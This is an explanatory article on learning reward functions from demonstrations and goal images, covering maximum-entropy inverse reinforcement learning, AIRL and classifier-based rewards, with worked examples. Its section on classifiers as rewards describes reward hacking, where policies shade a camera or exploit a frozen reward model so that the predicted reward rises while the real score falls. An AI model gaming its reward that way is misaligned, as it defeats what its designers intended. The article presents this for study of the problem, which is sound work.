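# Learning reward functions from demonstrations and goal images: maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, AIRL and VICE

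## What it means to learn a reward from examples

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, using a number called the reward that scores what it does. Reward learning infers the reward from examples, for tasks where nobody can write a reward that captures what they intend. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and its adversarial form, AIRL, use recordings of an expert doing the task. VICE instead learns from examples of the finished task, often photographs.

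Suppose a robot arm has to push a mug onto a coaster, using only camera images. A person looking at the images can tell at a glance whether the mug is in place, but writing that judgement as a formula over pixels is much harder. One candidate reward scores each image by its pixel-by-pixel similarity to a photograph of the finished scene. But the arm fills far more of the image than the mug does, so matching the arm's position in the photograph can raise the score more than moving the mug. A second candidate uses a mug detector and penalises the mug's distance from the coaster, but then any detector error becomes an error in the reward, including errors made when the gripper hides the mug. A third gives a reward of 1 when the mug is on the coaster and 0 otherwise. This is close to what the engineer means, but it still requires a way to recognise a mug on a coaster, and an untrained arm gets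 no reward until it succeeds by luck.

So engineers add hints, such as a small bonus for keeping the gripper near the mug, and the hints become part of the objective. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, describes reward design as "as much art as science" because task-specific heuristics and the real aim end up in a single number. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe a difficulty that arises before anyone writes a reward. Games come with a score, but for most useful work the objective exists only in the user's intentions, and the user understands it only implicitly.

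### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The state s is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, here the positions and velocities of the mug and the arm. (A camera image shows only part of this, though many systems treat the image as the state.) An action a is a motor command. The dynamics p(s′|s, a) give the probability of each next state s′, and the reward r(s, a) is the score for taking action a in state s. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count toward the total, with a reward t steps ahead weighted by γᵗ.

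Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, separate the immediate reward from the value function, which measures how much reward a policy can expect from a state onwards. The Q-function does the same for a state and a first action:

V^π(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) | s₀ = s ]

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ V^π(s′) ]

A reward that looks like a harmless hint can keep a robot from finishing its task. Suppose the engineer gives a reward of 0.1 per step for keeping the gripper near the mug, and 5 when the mug reaches the coaster, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, a policy that hovers beside the mug forever gets a discounted return of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. A policy that starts beside the mug and reaches the coaster in twenty steps gets about 6, and the best policy under this reward never finishes the task.

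### Rewarding randomness as well as success

In ordinary reinforcement learning, at least one optimal policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in every state. This policy is too strict a model of a human expert. If the reward makes a straight push strictly best, it gives zero probability to the one push in ten that goes slightly crooked, so a single crooked push in the recordings rules out that reward.

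Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning softens this by paying the policy for its randomness. The objective is to maximise

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ], where H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s).

H is the entropy of the policy in state s: zero when one action is certain, largest when all actions are equally likely. The solution uses "soft" versions of the two value functions,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) ]

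V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

and the optimal policy is

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Better actions are exponentially more likely, but no action has probability zero. V(s) is a soft maximum: when one Q-value towers over the others, V(s) is nearly equal to it. (For continuous actions an integral replaces the sum.)

Levine derives this by working backwards from the last time step. In each state, the policy has to maximise Σₐ π(a|s)[Q(s, a) − log π(a|s)]. This equals V(s) minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and exp(Q − V). The divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they coincide, so the best policy is π = exp(Q − V). The maximum is therefore V(s), which is used as the state's value when solving the previous time step.

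With two actions whose Q-values are 2 and 1, V is log(e² + e) ≈ 2.31, and the policy takes the better action 73% of the time. Multiplying the entropy term by a temperature α changes how strongly the policy prefers the better action. At α = 0.1, the same Q-values give that action more than 99.99% of the probability, and as α approaches zero, the problem reduces to the ordinary one. Levine points out that dividing the reward by α has the same effect, so under this model the scale of a reward encodes how reliably the expert picks the better action.

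The formula for Q takes a plain expectation over s′, which matters when outcomes are uncertain. A more direct derivation conditions the whole trajectory, including the dynamics, on being optimal, and replaces that expectation with log E[exp V(s′)]. Suppose flinging the mug lands it perfectly one time in twenty, worth 10, and smashes it otherwise, worth −10. The expected value is −9, but the second formula gives about 7 because the exponential puts almost all the weight on the rare good outcome. The policy would then be more likely to fling the mug than to give it a steady push worth 5. Levine traces the error to an assumption that the policy can influence the dynamics, and corrects it by holding the dynamics fixed and optimising only the policy.

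### Running the problem backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses the problem discussed so far, which was to find a policy given a reward. The states, actions, dynamics and discount are known, and the task is to use an expert's demonstrations to find a reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the common linear version, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(s, a) = wᵀφ(s, a). For example, φ might list the distance from mug to coaster and the speed of the gripper. The goal is then to find weights w whose optimal policy has the same expected discounted feature totals as the expert's.

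Neither step from the recordings to the reward has a unique answer. Many policies fit the same demonstrations. If the expert always starts with the mug to the left of the coaster, any behaviour on the right-hand side fits the data. Even where the expert did go, a handful of recordings are too few to determine exact probabilities, and different routes across the table can have the same feature totals.

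Many rewards also explain the same policy. The worst case is a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal, the expert's included. Entropy regularisation removes that particular embarrassment, since a zero reward now explains only an expert who acts uniformly at random (assuming the same actions are available in every state). A large family of rewards survives all the same. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states it in closed form, as a lemma from earlier work. For a policy that gives every action some probability, pick any function νₜ(s) of time and state that is zero at the final step. Then the policy is optimal for the reward

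rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a|s) + νₜ(s) − γ E[ νₜ₊₁(s′) ].

This is the soft-policy formula rearranged, with ν in place of the value function. With ten states and four actions, the reward has forty entries per time step. Knowing the expert's policy exactly puts thirty independent constraints on them, so ten degrees of freedom remain however many demonstrations we collect. This remaining freedom has the form of potential-based shaping, which changes a reward without changing the optimal policy.

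Extra assumptions narrow the family of candidate rewards, but not necessarily to one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) penalises rewards that make undemonstrated actions look optimal, and requires the reward to rank better demonstrators above worse ones. Many rewards can still remain, so the method picks one that maximises the gap in return between the demonstrators and a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse. More than one reward may achieve this maximum.

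How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is used for. Gammelli and colleagues reproduce a guarantee from apprenticeship learning, an older method. If a policy's expected feature totals lie within ε of the expert's, its return lies within ε of the expert's under every linear reward whose weights have length at most 1. The true reward is one of these, provided it is linear in the chosen features, so the policy does nearly as well as the expert even if the recovered weights are wrong. But the guarantee covers only the dynamics under which the feature totals were compared. If the table, the mug or the arm changes, two rewards that led to the same behaviour before can lead to different behaviour.

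### Copying the expert or recovering the reward

Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to use demonstrations, doesn't learn a reward. It fits a policy directly to the recorded pairs of states and actions, as an ordinary prediction problem. Its standard weakness is that errors compound. A small error takes the arm to a state slightly unlike any in the recordings, which makes the next prediction worse. One remedy, DAgger, is to run the learned policy, have the expert label the states it reached with the actions they would have taken, and retrain on the enlarged data. This works well, but the expert has to keep labelling new states, and the policy still only imitates the expert.

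Gammelli and colleagues compare a cloned policy with a learned reward using the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. The cloned policy learns to turn right at a certain junction, which gives it no guidance at a junction the expert never visited. A learned reward might favour roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and a planner can apply that anywhere. Learning a reward also helps when the learner's body differs from the expert's. An arm with a flat paddle cannot copy the motions of a human hand wrapping around a mug, but it can find its own way to score well on a reward that depends on where the mug goes.

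A person can also inspect a reward. Leike and colleagues argue that anyone who understands the reward knows what the policy is optimising for, and can tell a fault in the reward from a fault in the policy. This mostly doesn't hold when the reward is a neural network over images, because its weights are no easier to interpret than a policy.

A learned reward might also let a policy outperform the demonstrator, but the case for this is weaker than it sounds. A method that assumes the expert is optimal can only return rewards under which no policy does better than the expert in the same setting. The entropy-regularised model leaves room for improvement because it treats the expert as noisy. Under this model, the crooked pushes count as mistakes, and a policy that optimises the reward more sharply makes fewer of them. A stronger arm or a longer search can also help. Leike and colleagues doubt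 that following demonstrated behaviour leads far beyond human level, because the demonstrator must first work out which actions produce a good result.

A person can supply outcome examples, such as fifty photographs of a mug on a coaster, by placing the mug by hand, without knowing how to operate the robot arm. Leike and colleagues base their research programme on the assumption that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour, and they count examples of goal states among the usable kinds of feedback. But the photographs show only the final state, so they don't rule out slamming the mug across the table if it comes to rest in the right place. Demonstrations show how the expert does the task, including the approach from the side and the slowing down before the coaster's edge. They also include a good deal that is irrelevant to the task, such as the expert's habit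 of raising the gripper between pushes, and the learner has to work out which parts matter.

### Classifiers as rewards

The usual way to get a reward from photographs is to train a binary classifier, a function that outputs the probability that an input belongs to the positive class rather than the negative one. In logistic regression, the standard method, a function f(x), which can be a neural network, gives each image x a score, and D(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−f(x))) converts the score into a probability. Training adjusts f to make log D(x) large on the positive examples and log(1 − D(x)) large on the negatives. With equal numbers of each, unlimited data and a flexible enough f, the best classifier is D(x) = p₊(x)/(p₊(x) + p₋(x)), where p₊ and p₋ are the densities of the two classes, so f(x) = log p₊(x) − log p₋(x). The score therefore depends as much on the choice of negatives as on the positives.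 The training data do not constrain the score where neither class has any examples.

A generative adversarial network trains two models in alternation. The generator produces artificial samples, and the discriminator is a classifier that learns to tell them from real data. The discriminator trains on real data and fresh samples from the generator, so its negative examples change during training. The generator trains to raise the probability that the discriminator assigns to its samples being real. Ideally, training ends when the generator's distribution matches the data and the discriminator can do no better than output ½ everywhere. In adversarial reward learning, the policy is the generator, and its trajectories or states are the artificial samples. AIRL gives the discriminator a special form so that a reward can be extracted from it, and VICE uses the policy's states as negatives and examples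 of success as positives.

A classifier can separate its training examples perfectly for the wrong reason. Suppose every photograph of success was taken on a sunny afternoon and every photograph of failure in the morning. The classifier could then sort the images as well by the direction of the shadows as by the position of the mug. Shadow direction is a shortcut, a feature that separates the training examples but does not determine whether the task is done or the behaviour is good. Test photographs from the same two sessions would not reveal that the classifier relies on the shortcut, because it works on those too.

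Reward hacking occurs when a policy obtains high reward in a way that does not accomplish the intended task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and closes its eyes. It also warns that a learned reward over a high-dimensional input, such as an image, may be open to hacking if it is pathologically high along even one dimension. A shortcut in the classifier can cause this, and optimisation makes the shortcut harmful. A classifier that relies on shadows might sort a fixed set of photographs without trouble, but a policy in training tries thousands of behaviours, and if shading the camera with the arm raises the score, it will tend to learn to do that.

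In practice, policies can exploit loopholes in learned rewards. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment on Atari video games in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new policy against it from scratch. The model's predicted reward kept rising while the actual game score plummeted. Other learned rewards have avoided this failure in gridworlds, Atari games and simulated motor control. Continuing to train the reward alongside the policy can close loopholes as the policy finds them, provided the new training data label the states it exploits as failures.

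## Fitting a reward with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Maximum-entropy IRL, the oldest of the three methods, starts with recordings of an expert and a list of features. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed it in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to model how taxi drivers choose their routes. In their model, the state is the road segment the driver is on, an action is a turn at the next junction, and the outcome of each turn is known in advance.

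### Matching the expert's averages

The engineer begins by choosing features φ(s, a), such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. Adding them up along a route τ gives the feature total F(τ), and the reward of the route is wᵀF(τ) for some unknown weights w. Let F̄ be the average feature total over the recorded trips. The method looks for a probability P(τ) for every possible route such that the model has the same averages as the expert:

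Σ P(τ) F(τ) = F̄.

Many distributions over routes can match the expert's average. Suppose three routes contain 0, 1 and 2 miles of motorway, and the expert averages 1 mile. A driver who always takes the 1-mile route matches this average, and so does one who never takes it and splits trips evenly between the other two. The average gives us no reason to assume either preference. Ziebart and colleagues choose the matching distribution with the highest entropy, which here gives each route a third of the trips.

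The exponential form follows from a short calculation. Attach a multiplier w to the feature constraint and a multiplier η to the condition that probabilities sum to 1, and maximise

−Σ P(τ) log P(τ) + wᵀ(Σ P(τ)F(τ) − F̄) + η(Σ P(τ) − 1).

Setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives log P(τ) = wᵀF(τ) + η − 1, and therefore

P(τ) = exp(wᵀF(τ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(wᵀF(τ′)).

The multipliers are the reward weights. The partition function Z sums over every route the driver could have taken. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely.

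This is the entropy-regularised policy from the previous section in another form. With deterministic transitions and γ = 1, multiplying exp(Q − V) along a route cancels the intermediate values and leaves exp(wᵀF(τ) − V(s₀)). So log Z is V(s₀), the soft value of the starting state.

### The gradient and the loop

To fit the weights, we maximise the average log-likelihood of the recorded trips, L(w) = wᵀF̄ − log Z(w). The derivative of log Z is the model's own average feature total, so

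∇L(w) = F̄ − Σ P(τ) F(τ).

The gradient of L is the expert's feature counts minus the model's expected feature counts. If the expert drives more motorway miles than the model predicts, gradient ascent raises the motorway weight. L is concave when actions have deterministic outcomes, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a maximum that is only local.

Suppose an expert chooses between two routes with feature values 1 and 0, and takes the first route 3 times in 4. At weight w = 0, the model takes each route half the time, and the gradient is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. A step of size 1 moves the weight to 0.25, where the model takes the first route 56% of the time and the gradient is 0.19. The updates stop when exp(w)/(exp(w) + 1) = 0.75, at w = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

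If the expert had taken the first route on every trip, no finite weight would match that behavior, and w would keep growing during fitting. A penalty on large weights prevents this. With a penalty of 0.05w², w settles at about 1.63, but this value depends as much on the penalty as on the recordings. Ziebart and colleagues use an update rule with a similar effect, partly because averages from a limited number of trips are uncertain.

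With real roads, the number of routes grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can list them to compute the model's averages. The algorithm uses a recursion instead:

1. Start at the destination and work backwards, computing the soft values Q and V for the current weights, and from them the policy π.
2. Start from the initial state and work forwards, using π and the dynamics to compute how often the model expects to visit each state and take each action.
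3. Multiply those expected visits by the features to get the model's averages, subtract them from F̄, and move the weights in that direction.

The loop repeats until the two sets of averages agree.

### When the outcome is partly luck

The trajectory formula exp(wᵀF(τ))/Z holds only when the dynamics are deterministic. For random dynamics, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied it by the probability of each transition in the trajectory. They said that this is an approximation, which assumes that randomness has little effect on behaviour. The backward pass then computes log E[exp V(s′)], which is an over-optimistic average. Levine attributes this optimism to treating the outcomes of random transitions as something the policy can influence.

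A small example shows what this does to a fitted reward. A driver can take a steady road that takes 20 minutes, or a bridge that takes 10 or 40 minutes with equal probability, 25 on average. The driver follows the soft-optimal policy with a penalty of 2.2 per ten minutes, and so takes the steady road 75% of the time. At that same penalty, the trajectory formula predicts the steady road only 18% of the time, because it gives most of the probability to the ten-minute crossing. No penalty raises the prediction above 52%. The fitting loop therefore never converges. At every penalty, the model's trips take longer on average than the driver's, so each update raises the penalty. Beyond about 0.23 per ten minutes, raising it sends even more of the model's trips over the bridge.

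Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) corrected this in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* by holding the dynamics fixed and maximising the causal entropy, which is the sum over time of the entropy of each action given only the states and actions so far. The driver picks a road before finding out whether the bridge is clear, so the model's choice of road must not depend on whether it is. The solution is the soft-optimal policy of the previous section, with wᵀφ(s, a) as the reward and γ = 1, so Q uses the plain average E[V(s′)]. The gradient is still the expert's feature averages minus the model's, so only the backward pass changes. When outcomes are certain, the two versions are identical. The paper also proves that this policy has the smallest worst-case prediction loss over all behaviours with the given feature averages.

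Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum-causal-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on a simulated helicopter. They added noise to an optimal hovering controller to produce five flights of 100 time steps each, then learned a cost function from them. An earlier method, maximum margin planning, looks for a cost under which the demonstrations beat every alternative. No such cost exists for these noisy flights, and the resulting controller performed badly. The controller optimised for the maximum-causal-entropy cost did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost, and often better. But this was close to a best case for the method, because the flaws in the flights were random noise around an optimal controller.

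Human experts may deviate for other reasons. Economists have long used a model called dynamic discrete choice, in which a person always takes the best option after adding a private random bonus to each one. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with the right distribution for the bonus, this model gives the same probabilities as entropy regularisation, so no amount of recorded behaviour can distinguish the two. The difference matters when we want a policy that outperforms the demonstrator. A policy that always takes the first route improves on our driver if the trips on the second route were mistakes, but it does worse if the driver had a good reason for them, such as a passenger who wanted to stop for flowers.

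### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

For the original study, Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They represented the roads around Pittsburgh as over 300,000 states and 900,000 actions, and described each route with 22 features, such as miles at each speed level and the number of hard left turns. After discarding trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, they trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403. To save computing time, they summed over only a set of reasonably good routes.

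Given a trip's start and destination, the model's most likely route overlapped with 78.8% of the distance actually driven. Predicting the fastest route scored 72.4%, maximum margin planning 75.3%, and the best alternative 77.7%. The lead over the best alternative is small but statistically significant. The difference is larger in the probability assigned to the real routes. Their average log probability was −6.85 under the maximum-entropy model and −7.91 under the only other method that could produce probabilities, so the maximum-entropy model made a typical real route nearly three times as likely.

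The rival model assigns probabilities at each junction separately, using the value of the best route after each turn. Suppose one turn leads directly to the destination, while the other leads to a second fork with two routes, and all three routes are equally good. The rival model assigns 50% to the direct route and 25% to each of the others. Maximum-entropy IRL assigns a third to each, because the soft value of a turn grows with the number of good routes it leads to. Ziebart and colleagues consider this an advantage, and it is one when the routes are distinct. But splitting one road into two nearly identical lanes would double that road's share of the traffic relative to the others, even though drivers would have no more reason to choose it.

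A missing feature is a more serious problem. The study had no features for weather or time of day, and Ziebart and colleagues list both as future work, with the example of drivers avoiding a steep road in winter. If the steep roads in the data also tend to have one lane, the fit can match the feature averages by lowering the weight on one-lane roads. The reward then penalizes flat one-lane roads, even in July. More recordings from the same winter would only make the wrong weight more precise. The guarantee that comes with matching averages doesn't help either, because it covers only rewards built from the features in the model.

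*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes how early work relied heavily on hand-picked features. A neural network can replace the weighted sum of those features and build its own from raw inputs. The gradient keeps the same form, with the derivative of the network's reward in place of F, but the likelihood is no longer concave in the network's parameters. The network also can't learn the effect of anything missing from its inputs, such as unrecorded weather.

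Pooling data from different drivers causes a similar error. If half of them prefer motorways and half avoid them, the fitted weight for motorways can be zero, which describes none of the drivers. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* addresses this by sorting the trajectories into groups while fitting a separate set of weights to each group.

### The cost of planning inside the loop

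Every gradient step requires the model's averages, which change whenever the weights do, so the algorithm has to solve a complete planning problem before each small step. A single backward pass visits every action in every state at every time step. For the Pittsburgh network and trips of 100 segments, that is about 90 million operations, and each destination needs a separate pass. With an infinite horizon, Kang gives the standard bound, in which the error shrinks by at least a factor of γ per sweep, so at γ = 0.99 a thousandfold reduction can take nearly 700 sweeps. If the state is a camera image, sweeping over every state is impossible.

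Larger applications therefore estimate the model's averages from samples. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this with fraud sequences from the payment company Ant International, treating the fraudsters as the experts. The state is the history of payments and their outcomes, and an action sets the card, device, amount and waiting time for the next attempt. There are far too many combinations to list, so the method draws a limited set of candidates at each step and trains a policy to choose among them. It then compares feature averages between real and generated sequences, updates the reward weights, and trains the policy further without fully solving the planning problem.

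He and colleagues kept the reward linear so that analysts could interpret it. One feature, for example, records a fraudster switching cards but keeping the same device after a rejection. They report that adding the generated sequences to the training data improved fraud detectors more than other generators did, and that tests on the live system confirmed the benefit. This is good evidence that the policy produces useful sequences, but weaker evidence about what fraudsters want, because the weights depend on the chosen features and on a simulator (adapted from the company's own risk-control system) that supplied the outcomes of the generated payments.

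AIRL, the subject of the next section, also trains the policy alongside the reward, but with a discriminator in place of the feature comparison.

### Estimating the policy first

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) also avoids the inner loop, without searching for the reward directly. It first fits the expert's policy with an ordinary classifier that predicts the action from the state. The logarithm of that policy is already a valid reward, because the previous section's formula for compatible rewards reduces to it when ν is zero.

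To pick one reward out of that family, the method adds a normalisation. The user specifies a reference distribution over actions, μ(a|s), and the average reward g(s) that it should have in each state. A common choice is an anchor action, such as doing nothing, with a known reward of zero. The algorithm then solves

Q(s, a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ E[ Σ μ(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′) ]

and returns

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ μ(a′|s) Q(s, a′) + g(s).

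Since μ is fixed, the equation for Q is linear and involves no optimisation. Each round of regression uses the previous estimate of Q to compute targets for the recorded transitions, then fits a new Q to those targets.

In the two-route example, the classifier learns probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, whose logarithms are −0.29 and −1.39. If the second route is the anchor, with reward zero, the first route's reward is −0.29 + 1.39 = 1.10. This is the same value as before, ln 3, but computing it required no planning.

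The experiments compare the method with DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns its value function only from moments when the expert took the anchor action. In a synthetic environment where the anchor action's true reward was zero, with 200 trajectories and few anchor actions, the new method's mean squared reward error was 0.91, compared with 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and frequent anchor actions, the errors were close, at 0.60 for the new method and 0.70 for DeepPQR. With 40 actions to choose from, DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while the new method's stayed below 0.5. The new method's advantage therefore comes mostly from using all the data when anchor actions are scarce.

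If the dynamics and discount stay the same, the choice of anchor doesn't affect how policies are ranked, because log π ranks them exactly as the normalised reward does. The choice can matter if the dynamics change, and we can't confirm from the recordings that doing nothing was worth zero to the expert.

The first step also shows that a perfect fit is no evidence that the expert was noisily rational, or even trying to achieve anything, because the reward log π explains any policy that gives every action some probability. The paper cites Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, who study what happens when the assumed model of the expert is wrong. The method still returns a well-defined reward, but it may not be the one the expert cares about.

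Suppose a driver wrongly believes that a bridge is always slow, and so takes it only one time in four when it is just as fast as the alternative. If the features include one for bridges, the fitted reward will include a penalty of 1.10 for using them. Optimising a policy more sharply on this reward makes the mistake worse, because the policy never takes the bridge, although the same sharpening would remove random noise. Uneven attention causes a different error. A driver who chooses routes carefully downtown but carelessly in the suburbs will appear not to care which suburban road is better.

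### From policy errors to reward errors

Even when the model of the expert is right, the classifier only estimates the policy, and the reward depends on the logarithm of that estimate. If the true probability of a rare action is 0.01 and the classifier estimates 0.001, the policies look almost the same, but the reward is already off by 2.3, more than twice the difference between the routes in our example. Nearly deterministic experts are the hardest to learn from in this respect, because they leave many actions almost untried.

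The classification-and-regression method can amplify such errors further, because its Q-function adds them up over future steps. Under ideal data coverage, its error bound multiplies the error in log π by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. Poor coverage increases the bound by at least another factor of 4.5 if the expert takes the anchor action only one time in twenty in some state. These are worst cases, and the method did much better in the simulations above.

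Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, avoid that amplification by choosing, among all the rewards that explain the expert's policy, the one with the smallest average square over the states and actions the expert visits. Finding it is an orthogonal projection, which can't increase the distance between the true log-policy and the estimate. This doesn't contradict the other bound, since the two methods estimate different rewards. The smallest reward is easy to estimate, but there is no particular reason to think it is the expert's own.

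The projection also requires the dynamics. When these are unknown, Belomestny and colleagues split the total error into four parts: estimating the policy, approximating the dynamics with a finite set of functions, using the estimated policy in place of the real one in that approximation, and stopping the final algorithm after finitely many steps. The factor γ/(1 − γ) reappears in the second part, where it does amplify errors in the dynamics.

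They also work out how much data the policy estimate needs. The squared reward error falls roughly as N to the power −2β/(2β + d), where N is the number of recorded steps, d is the number of state dimensions and β measures how smooth the expert's Q-function is. For β = 2, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as much data with two state dimensions, and 64 times as much with twenty. A matching lower bound shows that no estimator can do substantially better without further assumptions. Consecutive steps of one recording are correlated, so they carry less information than the same number of independent samples.

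Both analyses measure the average error over states that the expert visits, and neither limits the error elsewhere. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* includes a gridworld experiment in which the algorithm infers both reward weights and forbidden squares from twenty trajectories. It correctly marked the water squares as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary squares that no expert had crossed. This happens because forbidding an unvisited square removes routes from the partition function Z without removing any demonstrated route, so the likelihood of the demonstrations can only stay the same or rise. A threshold on the improvement in likelihood limits these errors but didn't prevent them in the experiment.

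Ordinary reward weights behave similarly. Suppose no recorded trip uses a dirt road. If dirt roads were available, the gradient for that feature is always negative, and the weight keeps falling until a penalty stops it, whether the drivers hated dirt roads or just never needed one. If there were no dirt roads in the area, the gradient is zero and the weight stays at its initial value.

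## Training a reward and a policy together with AIRL

Instead of solving a planning problem after every change to the reward, we can estimate the partition function Z from samples. With deterministic dynamics, and any distribution q that gives every trajectory some probability,

Z = Σ exp(r(τ)) = E_q[ exp(r(τ)) / q(τ) ].

The number of samples this takes depends on q. In the earlier two-route example, the fitted reward is ln 3 for the first route and 0 for the second, so Z = 3 + 1 = 4. If we sample both routes equally often, each sample gives either 3/0.5 = 6 or 1/0.5 = 2, and we need many samples for the average to settle near 4. If we sample the first route three times in four, each sample gives either 3/0.75 = 4 or 1/0.25 = 4, so one sample is enough.

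The ideal sampler is therefore the entropy-regularised policy for the current reward, which we wanted to avoid computing. But an imperfect sampler still works, and a policy that was good for the last reward is usually decent for the next one. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) presents adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which keeps a single policy throughout training and improves it a little after each change to the reward. This improvement is ordinary reinforcement learning. The dynamics appear in both the policy's trajectory distribution and the model's, so they cancel in the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, and minimising that divergence is the same as maximising reward plus entropy.

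### Scoring whole trajectories

AIRL builds on a proposal that Chelsea Finn and colleagues made in 2016, which Fu and colleagues call GAN-GCL, short for generative adversarial network guided cost learning. It trains a discriminator to tell the expert's trajectories from the policy's. The best possible discriminator outputs p_E/(p_E + p_π), where p_E and p_π are the probabilities of the trajectory under the expert and the policy. We can compute the policy's action probabilities ourselves, so only the expert's side has to be learned. GAN-GCL writes that side as exp f(τ), where f is a learned function:

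D(τ) = exp f(τ) / (exp f(τ) + π(τ)).

Here π(τ) is the product of the policy's action probabilities along the trajectory. Random dynamics would multiply the numerator and denominator of the ratio by the same factor, which cancels.

Training this classifier also removes the need to compute the partition function Z, because the classifier learns the reward minus log Z directly. In the two-route example, the first route's reward is ln 3 and log Z is ln 4, so the best f for that route is ln 3 − ln 4 = ln 0.75.

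The proposal was theoretical, and Fu and colleagues, who believed they were the first to implement it, found that it learned very poorly. Suppose that at each of 100 steps, the expert takes the better of two actions 90% of the time and the policy takes it 50% of the time. For trajectories from this policy, the log of the ratio of the expert's probability to the policy's probability has a mean of −51 and a standard deviation of 11. The discriminator can assign every such trajectory a probability of nearly 1 of being fake, which leaves it little to learn from them. The policy's reward is this log ratio, a single number for the whole trajectory. Switching one action from worse to better raises the reward by 2.2, which is hard to detect when its standard deviation is 11.

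The discriminator also has very little data, since fifty demonstrations give it only fifty positive examples, which a neural network can easily memorise. Fu and colleagues report this kind of overfitting in their experiments.

### Scoring one step at a time

AIRL applies the same formula to a single state and action:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)).

Fifty demonstrations of 100 steps now give 5,000 positive examples (though neighbouring steps are similar), and each action gets its own score.

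This formula isn't what we would get by working out the best classifier for single steps. Kang points out that such a classifier would also have to account for all the histories that lead to a state. To see the effect, let d_E(s) and d_π(s) be how often the expert and the policy visit state s. If f is flexible enough to make D the best classifier, it has to be

f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) + log( d_E(s) / d_π(s) ),

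where π_E is the expert's policy. In a state that the expert visits twice as often as the policy does, f is 0.69 higher for every action. During training this extra term is useful, because it rewards the policy for going back to places where the expert spends time. Behaviour cloning has no such correction, which is one reason its errors compound. The term vanishes once the policy visits the same states as the expert.

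Kang therefore treats the one-step formula as a substitute for the trajectory classifier and justifies this by the training signals the formula gives the policy and the discriminator.

### Getting back to maximum entropy

The policy's reward in AIRL is the log-odds of the discriminator. Since 1 − D = π/(exp f + π), the denominators cancel:

log D(s, a) − log(1 − D(s, a)) = f(s, a) − log π(a|s).

This is pure algebra and holds for any f and any policy that gives the action some probability. Averaged over the policy's own actions, −log π is the policy's entropy. So a policy that maximises the total of this reward is solving the entropy-regularised problem with f as the reward function. (Fu and colleagues leave out discounting in their derivation, as do the steps below.)

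The discriminator maximises the average of log D on expert steps plus the average of log(1 − D) on policy steps. Writing out the logarithms gives

E_E[f] + E_π[log π] − 2 E_μ[log(exp f + π)],

where E_E and E_π are averages over expert steps and policy steps, and μ is a half-and-half mixture of the two. This requires equal numbers of each. The middle term doesn't depend on f, so the gradient with respect to the parameters of f is

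E_E[∇f] − E_μ[2D ∇f].

The maximum-entropy gradient was the expert's average minus the model's average. The first term here is the expert's average. The second is an average over the samples we have, each weighted by 2D. For it to equal the model's average, 2D has to be the correct importance weight, meaning the model's probability of the state and action divided by the mixture's. Multiplying the top and bottom of D by d_π(s) gives

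2D = exp f · d_π / (½ exp f · d_π + ½ π · d_π).

If the model visits states as often as the policy does and takes action a with probability exp f(s, a), the numerator is the model's probability. If the expert data also follow the model, the denominator is the mixture's probability.

The discriminator's gradient has the maximum-entropy form throughout training, but the two gradients are guaranteed to match only at the end. Fu and colleagues state that they match once the policy has fully optimised f, but that condition is slightly too weak. The optimal policy for f takes actions with probability exp(Q − V), which includes the value of everything that happens later, whereas the weight uses exp f alone. The two expressions agree only if f already equals Q − V, known as the advantage.

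Training ideally ends when the policy behaves exactly like the expert. The best discriminator then outputs ½ everywhere, so exp f = π_E and

f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s).

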